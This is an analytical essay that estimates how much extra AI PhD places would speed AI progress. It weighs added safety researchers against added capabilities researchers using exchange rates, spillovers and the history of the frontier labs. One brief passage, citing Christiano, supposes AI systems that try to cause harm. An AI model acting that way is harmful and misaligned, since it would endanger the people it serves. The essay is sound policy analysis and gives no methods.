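K is the computing power available for experiments, L is again the number of researchers, and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. Researchers and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If σ is 0, the scarcer input sets the limit, and more of the other adds nothing.

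The next table shows how much research effort rises when a company hires more researchers without buying more chips, if researchers and chips start in balance and have equal weight. The calculation doesn't include crowding.

| σ | 10% more researchers | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | +5% | +47% | +361% |
| 1 | +5% | +41% | +216% |
| 0.5 (complements) | +5% | +33% | +82% |
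| 0 (perfect complements) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the debate about σ concerns very large increases in the number of researchers, such as millions of AI systems doing research. For example, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with a σ of about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. More PhD places would increase the number of researchers by at most a few per cent, and for an increase that small, σ makes almost no difference unless it is very close to zero. Even with a σ of 0.1, 10% more researchers would speed up progress by nearly 4%.

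This holds only while people and chips are roughly in balance. If σ is 0.5 and a company already has ten times as many researchers as its chips can properly support, 10% more researchers would add less than 1% to research effort. Knowing whether a shortage of chips already limits researchers is therefore more useful for predicting what extra graduates would add than knowing σ exactly.

### Estimates from frontier labs

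Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers during that time. According to the formula, when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The companies' computing power per researcher rose so much that Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute computing power and researchers for each other.

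But the models researchers were trying to improve also became much larger, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, which replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

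Both versions use the same spending data but lead to different conclusions. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power and a shrinking share on pay. Chips were getting cheaper, so the version based on computing power implies that companies were switching to the cheaper input. But near-frontier experiments were getting more expensive, because models grew faster than chip prices fell, so the version based on experiments implies that companies were paying rising prices for something they couldn't do without.

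It isn't obvious which version is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. The second depends heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of training.

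Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with only recent years, without 2024 and with DeepMind alone, where the pay data are best. The estimates based on computing power stayed well above 1, and those based on experiments stayed near or below zero. Another check matters more than they suggest, because calculating the price of computing power differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and computing power mild complements.

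Newer work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves computing power for experiments out of its model, but notes that this computing power could be a strong complement to researchers. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate is based on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

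### What companies' budgets imply

For a small increase in the number of researchers, company budgets are a simpler guide than σ. Suppose a lab spends a third of its research budget on people and two-thirds on computing power. If the last dollar spent on chips had added more to research effort than the last dollar spent on people, the lab should have moved money from people to chips until the two were equal. Once they are equal, hiring 1% more researchers costs a third of 1% of the budget and adds about a third of 1% to research effort. The power on researchers, before crowding, is therefore their share of spending.

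Cunningham and colleagues use this reasoning and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites a similar figure for OpenAI, about 0.67 for computing power, which leaves 0.33 for people. It also estimates that if computing power and the number of researchers both grew half as fast, growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete would fall by 50%. If only computing power slowed and companies kept hiring at the old rate, that growth would still fall by about 45%, so the extra researchers would make up for only a tenth of the loss.

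*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a higher figure, 0.7, because pay makes up around 70% of American R&D spending overall. That is probably too high for frontier labs, which spend unusually large amounts on chips, but it may be more accurate for universities, which spend little on them.

Budgets show what companies believe about the value of people and chips, and companies can be wrong. They also can't always buy as many chips as they want. A lab that can't get enough chips will spend too large a share of its budget on people, and an extra researcher there will add less than that share implies.

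Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to get better evidence by asking managers at the labs how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their computing power, or both. The managers' answers would be only opinions, though probably better informed than anything outsiders can work out from budgets. A lab could also give randomly chosen teams more people or more chips, but that would be expensive.

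### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey on this question, which covered researchers in general rather than managers at the labs. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In autumn 2023, the survey asked some of them to estimate how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if only half as much of one input had been available. The inputs were researcher effort, cheaper computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

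Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen less, and least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. But they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and the differences between them were small. Grace and colleagues so concluded that the answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

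The comparison is not quite fair to researchers, because the question didn't cut every input equally. It halved the amount of the other inputs, but for computing it halved the fall in costs on a logarithmic scale. If the cost had really fallen 100-fold, respondents had to imagine a 10-fold fall, which would have left computing ten times as expensive as it was. That is a much larger cut than halving the number of researchers, so it isn't surprising that respondents expected it to slow AI progress more.

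Other problems make the answers a rough guide at best. Individual estimates varied widely, and suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. Progress in algorithms also depends partly on researcher effort, so it is hard to imagine one changing without the other. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that people working in industry were only 61% as common in a sample of respondents as in a sample of non-respondents. The survey may therefore underrepresent the people who know most about how frontier labs use their chips.

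A newer round would be useful because the labs have grown a great deal since 2023. AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, published an explanation of its methods on its blog in October 2025, but no new results seem to have followed.

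### How much frontier progress comes from universities

Companies train most notable AI models, but some of the most important methods they use came from students. In 2012, two graduate students at the University of Toronto and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, built AlexNet, an image recognition system whose success led much of the field to take up deep learning. Two doctoral students, one in Amsterdam and one in Toronto, published the training algorithm Adam in 2014, and companies still train large language models with versions of it. In 2022, a Stanford PhD student and his colleagues published FlashAttention, which speeds up training by reducing the amount of data that chips have to move.

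Companies have an equally impressive list, including Google's transformer. Such examples show that doctoral students can speed up frontier AI, but not how often they do, because people remember the successes and forget the thousands of theses that no company used. Nobody seems to have traced the methods in a current frontier model back to the people who invented them. Companies keep many recent methods secret, so outsiders could do this only for older ones.

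None of the three student inventions required a training run anywhere near the size of today's largest, but such inventions may now be less common. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports University of Chicago research that found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If both are right, a student with eight chips can't test many of the ideas that matter most to a frontier lab.

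Universities also train the people companies hire, but it is unclear how much recent graduates contribute. They account for only a small part of the growth in leading companies' research staff, though companies pay a great deal for particular people, so some graduates may contribute disproportionately.

An average university researcher probably speeds up frontier AI less than an average researcher at a frontier lab, because university researchers have fewer chips. We can only guess how much less. The estimates of σ don't help, because Whitfill and Wu counted only the companies' own staff. Any ideas those companies took from universities would be counted as the work of company researchers, which would make extra company staff look more productive than they are.

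### An estimate for 1,000 extra graduates

Suppose general places produce 1,000 additional PhDs, all working at the same time. If 45% of them do capabilities research, as in the original example, they add 450 capabilities researchers. Their effect depends on how many people already do such research.

Grace and colleagues sent their survey to more than 20,000 people who had published at six conferences and journals in one year. Zeki Data counted 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten AI companies. The two groups overlap, but the field has grown since 2023, and both counts leave out many people who publish elsewhere or work for other companies. The main estimate here uses a research workforce of 50,000. Readers who think only a core group of researchers affects frontier progress may prefer 20,000, but that figure overstates the effect unless all 450 graduates join the core group.

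The low estimate for the power on researchers is 0.1, found by multiplying the one-third share from company budgets by a guess of 0.3 for crowding. The high estimate is 0.5, found by multiplying the 0.7 share by the crowding power of 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and rounded. Nobody has measured crowding in AI well enough to choose between these estimates.

Adding researchers mostly improves algorithms and other software, and doesn't directly give companies more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and greater use of computing power for the other half. The estimate therefore halves the effect on software to get the effect on overall AI progress.

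With a workforce of 50,000 and a power of 0.5, the calculation is:

- Growth in the workforce: 50,450 ÷ 50,000 = 1.009, or 0.9% more researchers
- Effect on software: 1.009^0.5 = 1.0045, or 0.45% faster progress
- Extra software progress in a year: 0.45% of 365 days = 1.6 days
- Extra AI progress overall: half of 1.6 days = 0.8 days

| Research workforce | Extra progress in the first year, power 0.1 | Extra progress in the first year, power 0.5 |
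|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.2 days | 0.8 days |
| 20,000 | 0.4 days | 2.0 days |

An additional 1,000 PhDs would probably speed up AI by between a few hours and two days in the first year. The share who do capabilities research could be from a quarter to two-thirds, which would put the 0.8-day estimate between 0.5 and 1.2 days. Even if all 1,000 did capabilities research and the existing workforce were only 20,000, the speed-up would be 4.5 days with the high power. Speeding up AI by two weeks a year would take about 8,000 extra capabilities researchers, or nearly 18,000 additional PhDs, with the larger workforce and the high power.

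The true effect could be smaller. If Whitfill and Wu's version based on experiments is right and σ is zero, extra people add nothing until companies get more chips to test their ideas. Some of the 450 would also take jobs that other capable people would have filled. But the estimate treats every researcher as average, so it is too low if the extra places attract unusually able people. It already accounts for the chance of another invention as important as the transformer, which would speed up AI by far more than a day or two, provided the new graduates are as likely as existing researchers to make one.

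The speed-up fades as the extra researchers use up easier ideas, so multiplying the first-year figure by a 30-year career would overstate their effect. With a workforce of 50,000, and if total research effort keeps tripling each year, these graduates would eventually put AI about half a day to one day ahead, and the lead would then stop growing. If growth in research effort slowed to 20% a year, the eventual lead would be three to six days.

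AI systems that help with research could make the lead longer, because better algorithms lead to better AI systems, which then find more improvements. With Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures for this feedback, the lead would at most slightly more than double. If the feedback became strong enough to sustain itself, even a small early lead could keep growing. But AI systems would then soon be doing most of the research, and graduates who arrived in the early 2030s might be too late to add much.

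## Calculations that weigh added safety work against faster AI progress

A thousand additional PhDs from general places would probably bring AI forward by between a few hours and two days in their first year, and about 20 to 60 of them would do safety research. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many added capabilities researchers it takes to cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher. Nobody has measured this number, but the clearest published figures come from people at MATS and range from 5 to 100.

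### Published exchange rates

By 2023, critics were accusing programmes like MATS of speeding up AI, because some of their trainees might go into capabilities research. Kidd (2023) answered in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that one additional typical MATS participant working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers did pointless work, such as image generation, and that safety research had more easy problems left to solve.

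The point about easy problems is plausible, since perhaps a thousand people work mainly on technical safety research, while tens of thousands work on capabilities. The point about image generation is weaker. Kidd compares typical researchers, but a scheme that adds hundreds of people will also add a few exceptional ones. If one capabilities researcher in 100 achieves as much as 100 typical ones, average output is about twice that of a typical researcher, and the exchange rate halves unless output is just as uneven among safety researchers.

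Kidd also argued that most participants would have worked in AI anyway. Only 10% were undergraduates, and the typical participant was already studying for a master's degree or PhD in a technical subject. This argument is weaker for new PhD places, because they are meant to add people who would not otherwise have earned an AI doctorate.

Three years later, a MATS staff member put the break-even point at about one safety researcher to 100 capabilities researchers, though 1 to 10 also seemed reasonable to them. They gave these ratios in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. They didn't explain why the 1-to-100 figure is so much higher than Kidd's.

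One possible reason is that the companies grew faster than the safety field. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) says that frontier AI companies were growing two- to threefold a year, while the number of safety researchers grew by only 25%. After three years at those rates, there would be 4 to 14 times as many company staff per safety researcher. If the value of an extra safety researcher rose in proportion, an exchange rate of 5 to 10 would become 20 to 140. But company staff include salespeople, and Zeki Data's figures for research and engineering staff at ten AI companies show hiring growing by only 23% a year. At that rate, the ratio of staff to safety researchers would hardly have changed.

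In an online discussion after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF (training models on human preferences), guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because of crowding and the importance of computing power. If 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillovers, he thought they would speed up progress by less than 1%. He called this a rough argument and said that people should look at the facts of each case. His 3% figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3 on the number of researchers, for AI progress as a whole. That is slightly higher than the range used in the estimate for the 1,000 graduates, which was 0.1 to 0.5 for software alone, or 0.05 to 0.25 for AI progress as a whole. With a workforce of 50,000, his guess implies that the graduates' 450 capabilities researchers would bring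 AI forward by about a day in the first year.

Christiano's guess also makes it possible to calculate an exchange rate, if the only harm of faster progress is that safety researchers have less time. Suppose there are 50,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. Another 500 capabilities researchers are 1% more, so progress is about 0.3% faster and AI reaches any given level in about 0.3% less time. The safety field loses 0.3% of its work, or the work of 3 people, so about 167 capabilities researchers cancel one safety researcher. As a formula:

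exchange rate = (capabilities researchers ÷ safety researchers) ÷ power on researchers = (50,000 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 167

With 20,000 capabilities researchers and a power of 0.25, the exchange rate is 80.

This calculation leaves out everyone else who needs time to prepare for advanced AI, including governments, courts and companies that have to secure their software. If their lost time matters ten times as much as the safety researchers' lost time, the exchange rate falls from 167 to about 15, not far above Kidd's older figure. People who agree about how much extra researchers speed up AI could therefore still choose very different exchange rates, depending on how well they think society would use a few more days.

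Estimates of the absolute value of safety research are even less reliable. The model in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which Hazem attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25%, about 33 times as high. Hazem now endorses the model only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Such an error greatly affects comparisons of AI's dangers and benefits, but it affects the exchange rate less, because a higher chance of catastrophe makes safety work more valuable and faster progress more harmful in roughly the same proportion.

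### Two tests that can disagree

Some people judge a scheme by whether it raises the proportion of safety researchers. Another comment on Bergal's essay gives an invented example with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall to 7 to 1. The commenter called this much better, and thought it very pessimistic to assume that half the participants would go into capabilities.

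The improvement depends on the even split. If a scheme added 500 capabilities researchers but only 20 safety researchers, the ratio would worsen to 10.3 to 1. The proportion of safety researchers rises only if they make up a larger share of the new people than of the existing workforce.

The other test is whether the scheme's net effect is positive:

net effect = added safety researchers − (added capabilities researchers ÷ exchange rate)

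The net benefit is above zero only if the exchange rate exceeds the share of graduates who go into capabilities divided by the share who go into safety. If 50% go into capabilities and 2% into safety, the exchange rate must be above 25. If 10% go into capabilities and 60% into safety, it only has to be above 0.17.

The table starts from the same invented workforce of 10,000 and 1,000.

| Added capabilities researchers | Added safety researchers | New ratio | Exchange rate | Net effect in safety researchers |
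|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 7.0 to 1 | 5 | +400 |
| 500 | 20 | 10.3 to 1 | 100 | +15 |
| 400 | 50 | 9.9 to 1 | 5 | −30 |

The scheme that adds 500 capabilities researchers and 20 safety researchers lowers the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. It still does good overall for someone who thinks one safety researcher offsets the harm from 100 capabilities researchers, because the 20 would then offset 2,000. Someone who thinks one safety researcher offsets only 5 would conclude that the scheme adding 400 and 50 does harm overall, even though it improves the ratio, because the 50 would offset only 250.

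The tests always agree if the exchange rate equals the existing ratio, which is 10 in this example. The lost-time formula gives an exchange rate of about 33 for this workforce, so the ratio test would reject some schemes that do good. The ratio test in effect assumes that adding 1% more capabilities researchers loses the safety field 1% of its work, while Christiano's guess implies a loss of about 0.3%.

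In principle, the net effect is a better test than the ratio of safety to capabilities work, because there is no reason to want a certain ratio. One critic of a plan to move most AI researchers into safety pointed out that nobody knows how much safety research is enough. The amount needed might be twice the effort that goes into capabilities, or a millionth of it.

The ratio test is attractive because it needs only head counts, but the choice of count can reverse its result. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that there are about 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, or more than 300 to 1. Newer and narrower counts give roughly 50,000 and 1,000, or 50 to 1. General places add perhaps 4 to 33 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, so they would improve the ratio on either count. But if everyone who has recently written a safety paper counts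 as a safety researcher, the total is nearly 10,000 and the ratio is about 5 to 1, which most general schemes would make worse. This broader count may be the fairer comparison, because the range of 4 to 33 is also partly based on safety papers.

### The sums for general and targeted places

The ranges from earlier sections are used to calculate the exchange rate that each kind of place needs to break even. About 2–6% of graduates from general places go into safety, and between a quarter and two-thirds go into capabilities. For targeted places, 40–80% go into safety, but no scheme publishes a reliable capabilities share. The least favourable row for targeted places assumes that 73% of graduates stay in research and that everyone who doesn't do safety research works on capabilities. The most favourable row uses the 8:1 ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among MATS alumni.

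The last three columns show the net effect of 100 places, in safety researchers, if they produce 60 additional PhDs.

| | Safety share | Capabilities share | Exchange rate needed | Net effect at 5 | Net effect at 10 | Net effect at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, least favourable | 2% | 67% | 33 | −6.8 | −2.8 | +0.8 |
| General, middle | 4% | 45% | 11 | −3.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| General, most favourable | 6% | 25% | 4 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +3.5 |
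| Targeted, least favourable | 40% | 33% | 0.8 | +20 | +22 | +24 |
| Targeted, most favourable | 80% | 10% | 0.1 | +47 | +47 | +48 |

Targeted places do more good than harm at every published exchange rate. They would do net harm only if one extra capabilities researcher did more damage than one extra safety researcher did good, and none of these estimates comes close to that. The result also holds under considerable uncertainty about who the additional PhDs are. If a targeted scheme mostly funded people who would have written safety theses anyway, and only 20% of its additional PhDs went into safety while 40% went into capabilities, it would still break even at an exchange rate of only 2, meaning that one extra safety researcher offsets the harm from two extra capabilities researchers.

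Whether general places do good or harm depends on the exchange rate. At a rate of 100, they do good in every row. At 5 or 10, they do harm in the middle row, though at 10 the harm is too small to distinguish from zero. Displacement could make the result worse. In the earlier example where safety jobs were much more crowded than capabilities jobs, general places added 31 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. In that case, they do clear harm at a rate of 10 but still do a little good at 100.

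General places are an expensive way to fund safety research, even if their net effect is positive. UKRI's new AI and bioscience studentships cost about £125,000 each, so 100 general places at that price would cost about £12.5 million. In the middle row, at an exchange rate of 100, that is about £6 million for each safety researcher gained, compared with £260,000 to £520,000 for targeted places. General places make sense mainly for a government that wants more AI researchers for other reasons and needs to know whether the places would do any harm.

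The chance that graduates arrive too late shrinks all of these numbers but doesn't change which are positive, as long as that chance is the same for safety and capabilities work.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

These calculations assume that safety research has no effect on capabilities. Kidd disputed this in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, saying that all safety work is capabilities work. Using the common comparison of capabilities research to a plane's engine and safety research to its steering, he argued that passengers board more readily, and pay for a faster engine, once they know that the plane will land where they want.

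Spillovers are easy to add to the sums. If the average safety researcher advances capabilities k times as much as a capabilities researcher does, then:

exchange rate needed = (capabilities share ÷ safety share) + k

Christiano guessed that safety researchers would speed up progress by less than 1% and that an equal number of capabilities researchers would speed it up by 3%, which implies that k is below about one third. A k in that range would raise the exchange rate needed from 11 to at most 11.6 for general places, and from 0.17 to at most 0.5 for the targeted example with shares of 60% and 10%. Neither change affects the conclusions.

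The average could be much higher if safety researchers occasionally make a discovery that matters a great deal to AI companies. For example, ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own. Its work may have inspired AutoGPT, an early program that let the model pursue a goal step by step without a person directing it. One participant in an online discussion thought the group's work had made at most a few weeks' difference, because many other people were building similar tools.

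A few weeks is a large speedup in these estimates. Two weeks is 3.8% of a year, so if software accounts for half of AI progress, it has to advance 7.7% faster to gain that time. If the speed of software progress scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.5, that takes 16% more researchers, or about 8,000 in a workforce of 50,000. If 1,000 safety researchers caused one such accident every year, they would speed up AI as much as 8,000 capabilities researchers, so k would be about 8. At an exchange rate of 10, this would cancel 80% of the good the field does, and at 5 the harm would be greater than the good. By the lost-time calculation, though, the safety field loses only about 4% of a year's work when AI arrives two weeks sooner. Anyone who uses a low exchange rate therefore has much more reason to worry about spillovers.

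Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, takes spillovers more seriously than Christiano does. In their discussion, he said that the underlying goal was to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. But he didn't want researchers to estimate that ratio for their own projects, because they are uncertain, compete with each other, and can easily persuade themselves that a project that advances capabilities is worthwhile. He wanted them to aim for as little effect on general capabilities as possible, especially if the field was going to grow large.

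Christiano replied that a ratio is the wrong measure. A project that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities has a perfect ratio, but he thought it was worse than a project that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities. He proposed subtracting instead:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

The larger project is better if X is below 9, because 10 − X is then more than 1. This applies the net-effect test to projects instead of people. Christiano added that he had seen no reasonable calculation that supported so much emphasis on spillovers, and that avoiding them would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

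Hendrycks and Christiano disagree partly about what counts as a capability. Hendrycks means general abilities that improve performance on many tasks, such as reasoning or recognising images. He said research on resisting deliberately misleading inputs mostly doesn't improve capabilities in this sense, and he couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research. Christiano argued that companies can't sell systems that are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods, so fixing these faults makes AI more valuable even if the model is no cleverer. Hendrycks accepted that safer systems reach the market sooner, but thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Another participant expected interpretability to start inspiring better model designs, and linked to a 2022 paper as an early sign.

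Hendrycks's standard is at least measurable, and it lets a student choose a topic more carefully. Truthfulness combines accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents). Hendrycks counts accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety, so a thesis on honesty should have less spillover than one on truthfulness in general. *Safetywashing*, which he also co-wrote, compares models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores rise as models become more capable, so a better score on one of them is weak evidence of separate progress on safety.

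Christiano's subtraction is the right way for a funder to evaluate a whole scheme, but nobody can estimate X separately for 300 theses. For individual theses, a fellowship could ask each student to choose a topic with little effect on general benchmarks and to report that effect. It could enforce this rule with little effort, but the rule would exclude some valuable projects, possibly including one as important as RLHF.

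### Did RLHF hasten ChatGPT?

RLHF is a much-debated example. Hendrycks said that OpenAI's alignment team was instrumental in bringing out ChatGPT far earlier than would otherwise have happened, because it had trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano blamed much of the excitement on OpenAI's free public release of ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before and used it for research without attracting attention, although it believed a demonstration would have helped it raise money. He therefore argued that critics should object when a company creates hype, not when safety research makes a product more useful. He thought people concerned about safety had sped up AI mostly by helping OpenAI train GPT-3. He didn't consider this a spillover from safety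 research, because they had expected GPT-3 to be a big advance in capabilities.

Anthropic's restraint shows that a company can develop a method without setting off a race, but other companies may not do the same. A student who publishes a thesis also can't control who uses it.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "50-50" on whether RLHF had been worth it. He said the idea was already circulating and somebody else would soon have developed it. He also doubted that safety researchers would have achieved much in the extra time if ChatGPT had arrived a year or two later, because there were so few of them, and he said ChatGPT's success helped the field grow. Some important work also required better models. Researchers could run interesting experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer, only once models were good enough at arguing.

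If Kidd is right, the delay would have been worth little in 2022 because the safety field was small. By the same reasoning, a spillover would do more harm now, because losing a year in 2026 would mean losing a year of work by perhaps a thousand people or more, who have much better models to study.

A deeper objection is that some safety research may not reduce the dangers that matter most. A commenter on Bergal's essay worried about methods that keep today's models well behaved but stop working on much more capable ones. Such methods would help companies release products sooner without preparing them for the systems that came next. In the discussion under *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, one reader asked whether most safety researchers were working on product safety. The author expected some people's work to be harmful overall but noted that everyone disagreed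 about whose work that was.

If only a quarter of safety researchers do work that reduces the serious dangers, the exchange rate needed is four times as high. For general places, the middle figure rises from 11 to 45, so they fail at an exchange rate of 10 but pass at 100. For targeted places, the least favourable figure rises from 0.8 to 3.3, so they still pass at 5. Targeted places therefore remain worthwhile even on this fairly harsh view of the field, unless the other three-quarters of safety researchers also speed up AI considerably.

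### The founding of the frontier labs

People who worry about AI may also start companies that build it. A commenter on Bergal's essay wrote that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from efforts to get people to work on existential risk. The commenter thought such efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far if those companies count, but wasn't sure they should.

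Bergal, who posts as abergal, was not persuaded. She argued that if the movement takes the blame for the companies, it should also get credit for everything else it produced, including the wider group of people now trying to prevent a catastrophe. She thinks that without the movement, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. Another participant agreed that critics must count benefits as broadly as harms, and thought a long public record of concern about AI might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but still found it plausible that the overall effect had been harmful.

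Others add that it helps to have company leaders who admit that AI is dangerous, because the public and politicians take the warnings more seriously. If the leading companies had been Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia, their leaders might have dismissed the danger as science fiction. This may be true, but the benefit is very hard to quantify. The whole argument depends on imagining a world in which nobody worried about AI risk before 2010, and people can imagine that world very differently.

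Past speed-ups may also be a poor guide to the effect of new PhDs. Bergal expects any future speed-up from training safety researchers to be much smaller, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from people who have never thought about its risks. An AI company founded in 2033, for example, would be one of many.

The effect of such founders depends on how common they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 safety PhDs starts a company that brings 1,000 people into capabilities research who would otherwise have done something else. That adds one capabilities researcher per safety PhD, so the exchange rate needed rises by 1, which matters little if the actual rate is 10. If one in 100 did so, the exchange rate needed would rise by 10, and even targeted places would do harm at an actual rate of 10. Each company's effect should be smaller than this, because most of the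 people it hires would probably have worked on AI anyway. But a new frontier lab may push its rivals to move faster, which this calculation leaves out.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wanted more people to start safety organisations. A critic replied that the central examples of AI safety founders were surely the people behind Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd countered with a long list of research and training organisations. He knew of only two recent start-ups from the safety community that sold training material for AI agents, against about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The critic expected many more start-ups selling such material within a year or two, because the business had only recently become very profitable. Counting organisations is also misleading, since one frontier lab may affect the pace of AI more than all 150 safety organisations together.

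Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, considered a grant that came with a seat on OpenAI's board and may have encouraged people worried about AI to work at OpenAI. He guessed that their presence there was probably good overall because of their influence and safety research, though he didn't think their capabilities work was good in itself.

One participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay suggested asking whether a programme mainly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening. A fellowship's rules can influence where its fellows go. The Future of Life Institute's charity rule for fellows who join certain frontier labs is a strong example. MATS has taken a milder approach by paying less than an industry internship and asking applicants difficult questions about AI safety, which should put off people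 who mainly want a job in AI.

### If faster progress is good

All the calculations so far count faster progress as a harm. People who expect AI to cure diseases and raise incomes, and who think the dangers are small or manageable, would count it as a benefit. On their view, the minus sign in the net-effect formula becomes a plus, no exchange rate is needed, and general places do good whatever their graduates work on. Spillovers from safety research also become a benefit.

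One of the founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, argues that the case for slowing AI depends on many uncertain and questionable factual assumptions. Some people also argue that progress on capabilities makes AI safer, because more capable models understand better what people want. Christiano agrees that a smarter system is less likely to crash a car or misread a military crisis. But he is most concerned about systems that try to cause harm. For those, what matters is how safe they are by the time they are capable enough to be dangerous, and reaching that point sooner doesn't help.

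A middle position is that faster progress now is less harmful than it seems. According to Kidd, Christiano compared unused chips to dry tinder. If research stopped for a year while companies kept buying chips, progress would be steeper when it resumed, and society would have less time to adjust to each step. Similarly, a capabilities researcher who speeds up AI today may leave less room for a sudden jump later. If this cancelled half the harm, the exchange rate would double. The effect would matter less if a chip shortage limits progress, since there would then be no unused chips.

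Even someone who welcomes faster progress has to choose between general and targeted places. Suppose a capabilities researcher is worth v times as much as a safety researcher. With the middle shares for general places, and shares of 60% and 10% for targeted ones, each additional PhD is worth:

- general place: 0.04 + 0.45 × v
- targeted place: 0.60 + 0.10 × v

General places are better only if v is above 1.6. Someone who thinks AI needs safety research and capabilities research about equally should still prefer targeted places, because so few graduates of general places go into safety.

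Many funders will be unsure whether faster AI progress is good or bad. If they think both are equally likely, and the possible benefit is as large as the possible harm, the capabilities term cancels out. They can then compare the two kinds of places only by how many safety researchers they produce, which is about 2.4 per 100 general places and 24 to 48 per 100 targeted ones.
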